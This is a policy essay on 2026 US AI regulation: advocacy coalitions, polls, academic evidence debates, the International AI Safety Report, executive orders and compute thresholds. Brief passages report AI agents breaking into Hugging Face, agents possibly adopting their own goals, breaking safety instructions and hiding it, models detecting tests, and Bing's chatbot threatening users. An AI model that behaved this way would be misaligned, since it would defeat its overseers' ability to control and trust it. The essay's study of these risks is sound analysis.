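| Group | Pro-Human AI Declaration, March | Labour letter, spring | Letter on state laws, June | Civil rights letter, July | Letter to the Senate, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
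| Encode AI | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| ControlAI | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Public Citizen | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AFL-CIO | Its Tech Institute only | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Leadership Conference | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AI Now Institute | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Institute for Family Studies | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
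| EFF and ACLU | No | No | No | No | No |

Public Citizen is the only organisation on all five signatory lists. Safety groups have signed the labour movement's letter more readily than labour and civil rights groups have signed letters about catastrophic risk. An organisation's absence from a list is weak evidence that it disagrees, since it may have disliked one sentence, preferred to write its own letter, or never been invited to sign.

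Privacy gives the EFF at least one clear reason to be wary of its would-be allies. A Senate bill would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to check users' ages. *Reason* quotes the EFF's warning that "every chatbot interaction could feasibly be linked to your verified identity". Many parents' groups would accept that loss of privacy, but the EFF won't, because it exists partly to defend privacy, as Guariglia (2026) told a House subcommittee in *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D*.

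### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) appeared on 4 March. Participants wrote it in a series of workshops and ratified it in New Orleans, according to FLI's announcement, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026). The declaration has 908 individual and 313 organisational signatories.

Its 33 principles range from very broad to strict. One requires AI to be "transparent, accountable, reliable". Others would prohibit superintelligence until there is strong public support and scientific consensus that it is safe, forbid systems designed to improve themselves or resist shutdown, and require chatbots to be tested for effects such as increased suicidal thinking. Executives could face criminal penalties if their systems caused catastrophic harm.

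The signatories are unusually varied. Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, signed alongside Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. The head of the National Association of Evangelicals signed, as did the broadcaster Glenn Beck and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group. Their reasons differ from those of computer scientists who fear losing control of a model. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies accused Silicon Valley and the federal government of a "transhumanist project to supplant the human person and our families". The text accommodates this view with principles that protect family and religious life and deny AI legal personhood. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, also signed, so support for limits on superintelligence extends into the industry.

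None of the 33 principles mentions racial bias or discrimination. The closest concern liberty, privacy and shared prosperity. That may help explain why the Leadership Conference was missing in April. Its demand for disparate impact liability would have been difficult to include without losing conservative signatories. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute dealt with a similar problem by attaching its own statement, which asks for stronger bargaining rights and protection of workers' civil rights. It also warned against conceding that AI adoption is inevitable.

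The declaration leaves most of the difficult choices to legislators. It names no regulator, sets no threshold for which models count, and doesn't specify whether federal law should override state law. One signatory, the Project Liberty Institute, noted that the provisions on liability and competition would "need elaboration". A declaration can show politicians that a broad alliance exists without settling these questions, but a bill has to settle them.

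### The letter to the Senate

The September letter was much narrower. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that senators were then negotiating a bill that would impose a duty of care on developers and let Washington block unsafe models, while overriding state AI laws. On 16 September, four days after Amodei called for slower progress, twenty organisations and five individuals asked the Senate for three things. ARI (2026) published the text.

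They wanted the government to set binding safety standards it could enforce. A duty of care on its own requires a company to take reasonable steps, but the company is the first to judge what is reasonable. Officials or courts may disagree later, perhaps after an accident. With a government standard, the company would know beforehand what it has to do. But officials may choose the wrong precautions or fail to update them, which was Amodei's objection to detailed rules in 2024. A duty of care adapts more easily, so a good law might well use both.

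They also asked for compulsory, independent evaluation of models and of how companies develop them. They wanted evaluators to examine models before "internal" deployment as well as public release. This matters because the models in some of the summer's incidents had not reached the public. But the letter doesn't specify who would choose or pay the evaluators, or whether a bad result would stop a release. A month later, safety advocates attacked Anthropic's draft bill over these points, among other details.

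The third request was for a federal floor that leaves states free to go further. Without that freedom, a weak federal law could leave the public with less protection than before. This request also did the most to unite the signatories, because Common Sense Media wants to protect state laws on children and Encode wants to protect those on frontier models.

The letter does not call for a ban on superintelligence. ControlAI didn't sign it, although Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which advocates an international halt, signed as an individual. The letter also doesn't mention discrimination, workplace surveillance or jobs, and it lists additional rules on chatbots for children only among the measures that "deserve Congress's attention". Neither the AFL-CIO nor the Leadership Conference signed. Consumer groups had joined what was essentially a safety letter, much as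 ARI had joined the civil rights letter in July. The groups had become good at supporting each other's demands, but they had not combined them into one bill that they would all campaign for.

### What the polls can show

Both camps say the public agrees with them. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026) reports a February 2026 online survey that asked 1,004 likely American voters to choose between two visions. In one, people stay in charge of AI, companies are accountable for harm, privacy is strong and children are safe. In the other, AI develops quickly without heavy regulation, and markets decide what works. Respondents preferred the first by 80% to 10%, and 73% of Trump voters chose it.

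The wording explains much of the result. The first option bundles half a dozen attractive things and mentions no drawbacks, so a respondent who cared only about children, or only about privacy, would choose it. Few people would choose the second option unless they already disliked regulation. The poll also asked whether governments should prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Some 69% agreed and 9% disagreed. But it is easy to agree to a ban that lasts until the technology is safe, and the question didn't mention China or the medical advances that a ban might delay.

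FLI reported a margin of error of 4.7 points, compared with 3.1 for a simple random sample of the same size, probably because the responses were heavily weighted. The poll is therefore about as precise as a random sample of 435 people. This hardly matters with a lead of 70 points, and the poll's wording could shift the result by far more.

The Leadership Conference commissioned a poll with simpler questions. In May, Voss (2026), in *Support for Policies to Prevent AI Discrimination and Bias*, asked 1,000 adults, plus 400 more from minority groups, whether they favoured or opposed each proposal. Respondents came from an online panel that people choose to join. Three-quarters of them, including 72% of Republicans, favoured making companies that use AI for decisions about jobs, loans and housing prove that their systems do not discriminate. Support for testing systems for racial and gender bias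 before use was lower, at 66%. These questions are less loaded than FLI's pair of visions, but they also leave out what the proof would cost and who would judge it.

Academic surveys often use plainer wording. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people how far they agreed "that AI requires regulation", on a scale from one to seven, without first describing any harm. Even this wording can inflate support, because people tend to agree with survey statements. The labour letter cites polling in which 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans wanted to keep existing AI security rules. Smaller majorities, 63% and 59%, wanted new regulations to protect society.

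The polls show that a Republican senator can vote for AI safety rules without defying most Republican voters. They cannot show whether independent audits work, whether a federal law should override California's, or what voters would give up to get either. They also reveal little about how much people care. The essay on extinction risk cites a Seismic Foundation survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries, in which concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Campaigners have tried to make up for that by organising. In October 2026 Guardrails Action told candidates that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulation (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*).

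## What academics argue and where they divide

Campaigners and companies both quote academics who agree with them. Researchers disagree about which dangers are worst and how much proof governments need before acting. The camps overlap. In 2024 the computer scientist Dawn Song co-signed both an article by Yoshua Bengio on extreme AI risks and one asking for strong evidence before any drastic regulation.

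### Precaution under uncertainty

Bengio, a Turing Award winner at the Université de Montréal, is among the best-known academic advocates of early action. He argues that researchers cannot show that the next model will be safe, because they often cannot explain why a model behaves as it does and their tests can miss dangerous abilities. This argument doesn't depend on predicting a disaster. In *Yoshua Bengio*, an early 2026 interview with Transformer, he said that AI was advancing much faster than the means of managing its risks, which "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers".

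The Hugging Face break-in that summer gave him a real case. In September, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, announced a study of the break-in. The UN General Assembly created the 40-member panel, which Bengio co-chairs. The panel's default interpretation is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity, in which case better security might prevent a repeat. Its more serious concern is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. Safeguards designed today might then fail once agents can understand and plan around them.

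The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat uncertainty about this risk as evidence that AI will stay controllable. This reasoning is sound, but it doesn't settle which precautions are worth taking. The panel would start with incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards, which aviation and medicine already use. These measures are much milder than the bans some campaigners want.

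### Resilience and institutional reform

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) agree that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they think people and organisations will change more slowly than the technology, and that this will determine how quickly its effects are felt. For instance, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years.

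They criticise people who stop there and treat existing institutions as fixed. They would ask how to speed up drug testing, perhaps with computer simulations. They also object when people resist self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. At the other extreme, they argue, many AI executives and some of the industry's harshest critics wrongly think that AI's abilities alone will decide what happens. Two of the three had taken a similar view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which counted technologies as important as electricity and the internet as "normal".

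Their main policy is resilience, society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that work whichever model an attacker uses. A hospital with good backups and a way to operate without computers is safer whether an attacker uses an American model, a Chinese one or no AI at all, and it would be safer even if AI stopped improving.

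The three are also testing whether AI can take over AI research. They report rapid progress on tasks where success is easy to check, but in their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote. If AI cannot yet do open-ended research, society may have more time to adapt than some forecasts suggest.

One weakness in this position is that slow institutions delay the benefits of AI more than they delay attacks. A hospital has to approve a new tool before using it, but the operator who attacked schools and other organisations with an open-weight model in August 2026 needed no one's approval.

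Resilience is also largely untested. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of research on AI risks, that many measures were at an early stage or had not been systematically evaluated. Britain's AI Security Institute had awarded grants worth up to £4 million in total for protecting societal systems, while private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024 alone. Everyone benefits from a sturdier power grid, so no single company has enough reason to pay for it. Governments would probably have to fund or require resilience, so it is not an alternative to government action.

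### Accountability and market power

Many legal scholars and social scientists are more concerned with who controls AI and who is accountable for the harm it causes. In *How AI Fails Us* (2021), Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues argued that pursuing machines that outperform people tends to concentrate power and decision-making in "an engineering elite". They preferred systems that help people create and cooperate.

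The linguist Emily Bender rejects the category of AI itself. Her January 2026 article *Artificial Intelligence* argues that the term covers unrelated technologies, from chess programs to chatbots, and that grouping them together is part of a marketing pitch. On this view, a law about "AI" adopts the industry's framing. In *Six Problems With Talking About the "Ethical" or "Responsible" Use of "AI"* (2026), Bender and Muldowney also call the middle ground of "responsible" use untenable. This critique is a useful warning about definitions, but it gives little help to a legislator choosing between two kinds of audit.

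People harmed by AI can already sue, but they may struggle to trace the harm to a particular design choice, and the developer, the business using the model and the user may all share the blame. Companies also have a reason not to write dangers down. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, quote a legal website warning that an engineer's email about a design flaw could later be used against the company in court. They want the law to require records of risks and let courts compare a defendant's records with those of other developers. Companies would then have to keep records, though they could still have lawyers write them to reveal very little.

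### How much evidence should come first

In 2024 seventeen researchers, including Bommasani, Narayanan and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. They argued that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments pursue "highly committal policy". Such policy would presumably include a ban on a type of model, but not a requirement that developers fill in a form.

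The best argument for this standard, which investors also make, is that a government acting in ignorance will probably choose the wrong precaution. For example, after legislators adopted compute thresholds, developers found that they could also improve models by letting them use more computation while answering, which those thresholds do not count. Narayanan and Kapoor add in their book *AI Snake Oil* that there are no past data against which to check estimates of the risk from human-level AI, and they consider such estimates meaningless.

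Politicians made similar arguments against SB 1047, the California safety bill. Representative Zoe Lofgren and several colleagues wrote that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. In his veto message, Governor Newsom called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science".

Casper and colleagues reply that waiting produces biased evidence. One reason is that companies choose what to disclose. After its Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on the cause. Another reason is that some harms are harder to measure than others. Developers can easily train a model not to insult an ethnic group, but subtler prejudices in how it describes people survive. There is no data at all on harms that have never happened before. A government that acts only on existing evidence will therefore neglect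 some problems because nobody has studied them or because a company kept them quiet.

They also say that industries have long demanded more proof in order to delay regulation, as tobacco and fossil fuel companies did. They print three unlabelled quotations, from a doctor testifying about tobacco in 1965, a climate sceptic writing in 1990 and the Lofgren letter, and invite readers to guess which is which. The quotations sound alike, but the US Surgeon General had already concluded by 1965 that smoking causes lung cancer, whereas evidence about AI catastrophes is thin. Someone who sincerely doubts those risks would use much the same words as someone trying to delay regulation.

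Casper and colleagues' strongest point is the distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, and process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule and requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing information.

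They list 15 such measures, including a register of frontier models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Developers would also have to disclose any "safe harbour" policy, which is a promise not to punish outsiders who test a model in good faith. Without one, a researcher who tests a model for flaws may break the company's terms of use and lose access. By February 2025 the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15 measures, and the United States had done so for one, a government AI institute.

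Casper and colleagues call the downside of a registration rule "practically negligible", since at worst it creates some unnecessary paperwork. That is fair for registration, but an outside risk assessment costs much more.

The two sides have since moved closer. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) calls for the field's leading conference to help researchers reach agreement. It cites both Casper and colleagues and a later *Science* article in which Bommasani and 19 co-authors argue that policy should itself speed up the production of evidence. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom sought advice from a group led by three of the *Science* co-authors. The group's report recommended disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and SB 53 put versions of all three into law in 2025. This counts against the suspicion that calls for evidence only delay regulation,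 though SB 53 is milder than the bill Newsom vetoed.

Academics still disagree about whether governments should be able to block a model or require approval before its release. The 2024 article doesn't define a high standard of evidence. It sets four milestones, including a taxonomy of risks, but Casper and colleagues point out that existing work could be said to meet them already. They don't specify how much evidence a substantive rule needs either.

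Evidence about the effects of rules is scarce too. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) provides a method for comparing the policies of seven countries and the EU, but it scores their written provisions and does not estimate whether they work. Anyone who demands proof that frontier models are dangerous should also demand proof that regulating them would be harmful.

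### What waiting for proof can mean

Rare disasters are difficult for evidence-based policy. Suppose cyberattacks have blacked out a large region about once every ten years, and officials want to know whether new AI models have made these blackouts more common. They will accept that the rate has risen only if there was less than a 5% chance of seeing that many blackouts at the old rate.

At the old rate, three or more blackouts would occur in about 8% of decades and four or more in about 2%. Officials would therefore need to see four blackouts in ten years. The table shows how likely they are to get that proof, assuming that one blackout doesn't make another more likely.

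| True effect of AI on the rate | Blackouts expected in ten years | Chance of seeing at least four |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2% |
| Doubles it | 2 | 14% |
| Triples it | 3 | 35% |
| Multiplies it by five | 5 | 73% |

Even if AI had tripled the danger, officials would probably still lack proof after a decade, because the fourth blackout would come, on average, after about 13 years.

A better approach is to compare a rule's cost with the damage it would be expected to prevent. If each blackout costs $50 billion, tripling the rate adds two per decade, or $10 billion a year in damage. A strict rule that cost $2 billion a year and prevented half of the extra blackouts would avoid $5 billion a year in damage if AI had tripled the rate, and nothing if AI had no effect. It would be worth adopting if officials thought there was more than a 40% chance that AI had tripled the rate. For a reporting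 rule that cost $100 million a year and prevented a tenth of the extra blackouts, the threshold would be only 10%. Cheaper rules can therefore be justified with less evidence, and officials would not have to wait for four blackouts before adopting either of these.

Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly ask where the 40% would come from. Officials would have to rely on their judgement, which might be badly wrong. But officials who do nothing are also making a judgement, which is that the chance is below 40%.

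Incident reporting would partly solve this problem. Suppose that for every blackout there are 100 near misses, meaning attacks that operators only just stop. There would be about ten near misses a year at the old rate and 30 at the tripled one. Sixteen in a year would pass the 5% test, so officials would almost certainly detect the change within a year. But they would need a reliable count from before the change, because a new duty to report would itself increase the number of reports.

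Casper and colleagues make a similar point with the space shuttle Challenger, which had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. That record helped people dismiss safety warnings. But engineers had also found damaged seals after earlier shuttle flights, so there was evidence of the danger, and managers gave too much weight to the successful landings. The case supports recording near misses and acting on them better than it supports regulating without evidence.

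### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* is the main attempt to give governments a common account of the evidence. It grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government commissioned it, and the UK's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat, according to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report.

Bengio chairs a writing team of more than 30 people. Outside specialists review early drafts, and a fuller draft then goes to senior academics, companies, civil society groups and a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The countries named on the panel include China but not the United States. The writers decide which comments to accept, and Bengio has final responsibility. The first edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Two shorter updates came out in between,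 including the International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025), on technical safeguards.

In the latest edition, Bengio and colleagues conclude that general-purpose AI is improving faster than many experts expected, though it still fails at some simple tasks. Evidence for several risks has grown. Criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks, and in 2025 several developers added safeguards because they could not rule out that new models would help novices make biological weapons. Testing before release has become less reliable because models more often detect when they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues judge that current methods of managing risk are improving but insufficient. Early evidence shows no effect on overall employment, but some signs of falling demand for junior workers in fields such as writing.

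This edition leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, all of which the first edition covered, to concentrate on new risks at the frontier. It leaves the broader risks to others, including the UN panel. Rights groups can reasonably object that the best-known scientific review of AI safety omits the harms they care about most.

The edition, which covers evidence published before December 2025, concluded that current systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control. Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in doesn't strictly contradict that conclusion, because the edition defines loss of control as having no clear way to regain it, and people did stop the agents. The UN panel's broader definition covers any situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system.

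The International AI Safety Report describes licensing, thresholds and liability but makes no specific policy recommendations. It sets out an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may lock in measures that don't work, while waiting may leave people unprotected. Both opponents and supporters of a new law can cite this dilemma.

Readers have drawn different lessons from the International AI Safety Report. CADE, a civil society project, presents it as a call for evidence-based policymaking in *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*. Bengio, speaking for himself, treats the same findings as a reason for policymakers to act. Casper and colleagues argue for rules that would produce more evidence, and quote the report's 2024 interim version on how hard AI's social effects are to study. In forewords to the latest edition, Britain's minister emphasised security,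 trust and growth, while India's added fair access to computing power and "responsible openness".

Opponents still rarely cite the same science. Tran and colleagues describe research on US congressional committees and think tanks in which only 5% of the cited papers were cited by both the Democratic and Republican sides. But Casper, Bommasani and Kapoor were all in the writing group of the latest Safety Report, and Narayanan was a senior adviser. Although contributors may not endorse every line, their cooperation suggests that they disagree less about the evidence than about what governments should do with it.

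### Money, data and computing power

Companies with a stake in AI regulation pay for much of the research on AI. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS in 2023. Casper and colleagues also cite a study by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, who found that most of the computer science professors they examined had at some point worked for large technology companies or received money from them.

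Casper and colleagues make a more pointed complaint about the 2024 article on evidence-based policy, which did not list the ties that five of its 17 authors had to for-profit companies. One was a vice-president at Meta, and the others had co-founded technology businesses. The authors later added a note that some of them had unlisted affiliations, but did not name the companies. They should have disclosed these ties from the start, because readers might judge a call for caution about regulation differently if they knew that some of its authors could gain from that caution. The ties don't show that the argument is wrong, however, and the other 12 authors signed it too.

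Researchers who favour strict rules have funders with their own views on AI. Bengio runs LawZero, a non-profit that develops safer AI. Its first donors included the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Such a donor doesn't profit from weak rules, but it may prefer to fund people who already share its fears.

Dependence on company data and computing power may be a bigger problem, because it also affects academics who take no company money. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and Bengio and colleagues report that the cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Universities cannot repeat the training to check the results. Developers also keep their training data secret and use internal models that are more capable than any they sell, so outsiders may be studying outdated models. In *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating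 system for $916?*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used one company's claim to illustrate why independent evaluation matters.

The Safety Report has to work within these limits. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that reviewed its draft, and many of its sources come from AI companies. The report marks those sources with an asterisk so that readers can discount them, but this doesn't give readers other evidence to use instead.

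University associations generally stay out of the argument over frontier rules and ask for research money and access to computing, much as academic bodies did in the Action Plan consultation. Universities have supported, for example, the National AI Research Resource, a US programme that gives researchers computing time, data and models. These requests are self-interested, but public computing would also let academics study AI without a company's permission. They would still need AI companies' cooperation, or a law requiring it, to get access to unreleased models or internal test results.

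## Responses to US executive orders and the White House accord

Casper and the other academics who want better evidence would first require developers to disclose what they already know. The US government adopted a version of that idea in October 2023 and abandoned it 15 months later. Since then it has invited developers to share their models and obtained promises from them. Each step has renewed the debate over how much disclosure and testing the government should require.

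### Biden's duty to report

Biden's order told the Commerce Department to require reports from any company developing, or planning to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", the order's term for a large general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security or public health. Companies had to report their current and planned training, how they protected model weights from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model do something dangerous. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Companies with very large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

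Until the government issued its own testing guidance, the order only required a company to hand over the results of whatever tests it had run, though people often describe this as compulsory testing. The order did not let officials stop a release if the results were bad. Most of its other provisions were instructions to federal agencies, on subjects from privacy to jobs. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development*, an entry in a database of AI laws, accordingly lists the order as applying mainly to the government.

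The largest developers could accept these terms because they had made similar commitments to the White House that July, and Microsoft welcomed the order. NetChoice, the internet companies' trade association, called it a "red tape wishlist". Andreessen Horowitz's founders and Yann LeCun were among those who signed a letter to Biden warning that the order might restrict open-source AI. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, thought the order was good for openness on balance because it did not require developers to obtain licences or subject them to new liability. Rights groups focused mostly on the instructions on discrimination, which applied regardless of model size.

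### The legal objection

The order's legal basis met more serious opposition. A president cannot create duties for private companies by executive order alone. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped Harry Truman from seizing steel mills because Congress had not authorised the seizure. Biden therefore needed a statute and chose the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed during the Korean War to let the president direct industry towards military needs and gather information about it.

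In March 2024 a House subcommittee held a hearing titled "White House Overreach on AI". Critics argued there and elsewhere that Congress had written the Defense Production Act for defence emergencies and had never voted to supervise AI. If military uses were enough to bring a technology under the Act, they said, a president could demand regular reports from shipping firms, software companies and most laboratories without asking Congress. The Supreme Court had also ruled in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) that agencies need clear permission from Congress before deciding questions of great economic and political importance.

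The order's defenders could point out that Commerce had used the Act for decades to survey industries that supply the armed forces. Asking a handful of firms about models that might help someone design a weapon is not very different, and answering the questions didn't stop anyone from building or selling a model. This defence works better for an occasional survey than for the permanent rule Commerce proposed in September 2024, which would have required quarterly reports. The courts never settled the question because Trump revoked the order before Commerce finished the rule.

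An executive order that compels AI developers to act has to rely on an old statute that may not give the president enough authority. A voluntary order is legally safe, but developers can decline to cooperate. The next president can cancel either kind in a day. Compulsory testing before release, or a general power to block a dangerous model, would almost certainly need an act of Congress, and both OpenAI and the campaign groups eventually took their requests to Congress.

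### The repeal and the Action Plan

Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal Biden's order, saying it "hinders AI Innovation", and Trump did so on his first day back in office. The repeal ended a reporting requirement that investors and trade associations had opposed. But it did not cancel the voluntary agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic had signed in August 2024 to let the government's AI Safety Institute test their models. Anthropic asked the new administration to keep the institute, and officials did, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

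The Action Plan of July 2025 was more supportive of testing than its deregulatory language suggested. It acknowledged that the most powerful models might pose new national security risks and directed CAISI to evaluate them in partnership with their developers. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* lists evaluations, national security assessments and biosecurity among its priorities, alongside removing regulations. However, the plan did not require developers to report anything or submit models for testing.

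Anthropic praised the AI Action Plan's attention to testing but said the country still needed transparency rules for frontier developers. Mowshowitz, the newsletter writer who later attacked Anthropic's draft bill, titled his review *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*. Dozens of labour, environmental and consumer groups published a rival "People's AI Action Plan", accusing the White House of letting industry lobbyists write the rules. Karakanta and colleagues found that the White House plan mostly matched the private sector's concerns, which gives that accusation some support. Both reactions make sense, because safety researchers focused on the pages about dangerous models, while the other groups focused on how little the plan required of companies.

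OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* makes the best argument for giving the government a part in testing. It points out that federal agencies have classified intelligence, secure computing and expertise in chemical, biological and nuclear defence that no private firm can replicate. A developer can find out whether its model answers questions about a pathogen, but it may not be able to tell whether the answers would help a weapons programme, because the information needed to judge that is classified. This is a good reason for government testing, whether participation is mandatory or voluntary.

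### Thirty days' access

The June 2026 order set up a voluntary process for this kind of testing. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* describes the steps. A developer may ask the government whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model" under the classified cyber benchmark. If it does, the developer may give officials access for up to 30 days and work with them to choose "trusted partners", who receive the model early. The 30-day period comes before the trusted partners get the model, so the public could wait longer than 30 days. Many summaries wrongly place the period immediately before public release.

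An earlier plan had allowed 90 days, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*. Even after shortening the period, the White House denied that it had started regulating. It said it was not overseeing models, because doing so "would have chilling effects on free speech and innovation", according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*.

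One clause says the order does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This prevents officials from using the order as their authority for a licence, but Congress could still create one, and agencies keep any powers they have under other laws. Matt Petit, one of ten specialists whose reactions deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues (2026) collected in *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI*, treats the clause as a ban on such requirements, but its wording does not go that far.

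Supporters of the order think cooperation brings most of the benefit of regulation without the delay. Kit Conklin, another of the ten, compared the government's task of promoting both economic competitiveness and national security to the Federal Reserve's "dual mandate", and thought the order struck the right balance. Tess deBlanc-Knowles, a former White House adviser, thought the order would also help companies because the next developer would know what officials expected, whereas Anthropic had been forced to invent its own process for releasing Mythos safely.

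But deBlanc-Knowles warned that the scheme depends on goodwill, since a developer in a hurry could simply release its model. She also worried that companies would not know whether to deal with CAISI or the new cyber process. Will LaRivee noted that Anthropic and OpenAI already tested their models for hacking ability, so the order arguably formalised what they were doing. If so, it would change little at the most careful companies, and the least careful ones could decline to take part.

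Raul Brens doubted that 30 days was enough. Washington had taken about two months to respond to Mythos, and the organisations most exposed to attack are even slower. The window needs to be long enough to fix the flaws that a model could exploit, not to write a rule. A large bank might manage that in a month, but a rural hospital with one overworked technician probably wouldn't. Safa Shahwan Edwards said the order offers such places access to new tools without paying for the training to use them.

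Lawyers advising companies doubted that participation would stay optional. Mondaq's article suggested that it might become nearly mandatory in practice, because a developer that refused could attract national security scrutiny and damage its reputation. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advised developers to consider allowing for the 30 days in their release schedules and said that the framework could become the basis for more substantial oversight. Both critics and supporters of regulation have reason to dislike such informal pressure, because it gives companies no published standard to meet or clear decision to appeal, and gives the public no assurance that anyone tested the model.

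Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies at the White House in early August. They produced a framework but did not publish it, which annoyed smaller developers. Keeping the benchmark itself secret is defensible, because developers could otherwise train their models to do well on it, and attackers could learn which weaknesses officials had found. Those risks don't apply to publishing the procedure's steps and appeal rights, which small companies need to see in order to prepare. Steven Tiell made a broader version of this complaint in June, when he said that states and hospitals would have to act on assessments that they could not verify.

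### Which models a rule should cover

The June order uses a cyber benchmark instead of the threshold in Biden's order, 10^26 operations. California's SB 53 still uses that threshold, which its critics say means less every year. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with about one-sixth as much computation as a year earlier.

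The table shows what happens to a threshold if that rate continues. The last column uses an H100 chip running at about one quadrillion operations a second, its top speed for the arithmetic usual in training. (The figure of four quadrillion, which gives almost 800 years for 10^26 operations, assumes less precise arithmetic and counts operations that the chip skips.)

| Years after lawmakers set the threshold | Operations needed for an ability that first took 10^26 | Time on one H100 at full speed |
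|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | about 3,200 years |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | about 530 years |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | about 89 years |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | about 15 years |

After two years, a company with about 90 of these chips could in principle train such a model within a year. Chips don't run at full speed during training, so the company would need two or three times as many, which a well-funded startup could afford. The computation needed to reach the same ability would fall below the EU's lower threshold of 10^25 operations after about 15 months. The estimate of sixfold yearly progress is uncertain, and the rate may not hold for every ability. But even at threefold progress a year, the model would need 1.1 × 10^25 operations after two years, about a ninth of the original amount.

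In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. He added that outsiders had typically overestimated how much computation Anthropic used. If Biden's order had still been in force with its original compute threshold, Anthropic would not have had to report on those models. Kaplan's statement also weakens the case for Anthropic's June proposal, which relied on a compute threshold.

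The investor Guido Appenzeller has a different complaint, that cheaper chips will eventually bring hobbyists under rules meant for large companies. He fears that a fixed threshold will cover too many models, while Kaplan's figures suggest that it already misses important ones. Both problems can occur at once, because a cheap but wasteful training run may cross 10^26 and produce a mediocre model while a better-designed run stays below it.

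Biden's order partly addressed this by telling Commerce to revise the technical conditions regularly. But to keep up with sixfold annual progress, a regulator would have to cut the threshold to 2.8 × 10^24 operations within two years. Many more companies would then exceed it, and if each had to meet every duty, the rules would soon burden the small firms that thresholds are supposed to spare.

The case for keeping the compute threshold is therefore strongest when crossing it triggers very few requirements. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue for using compute as an initial filter to pick out models for a closer look, with other evidence deciding what the developer must do next. A developer can calculate the figure before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

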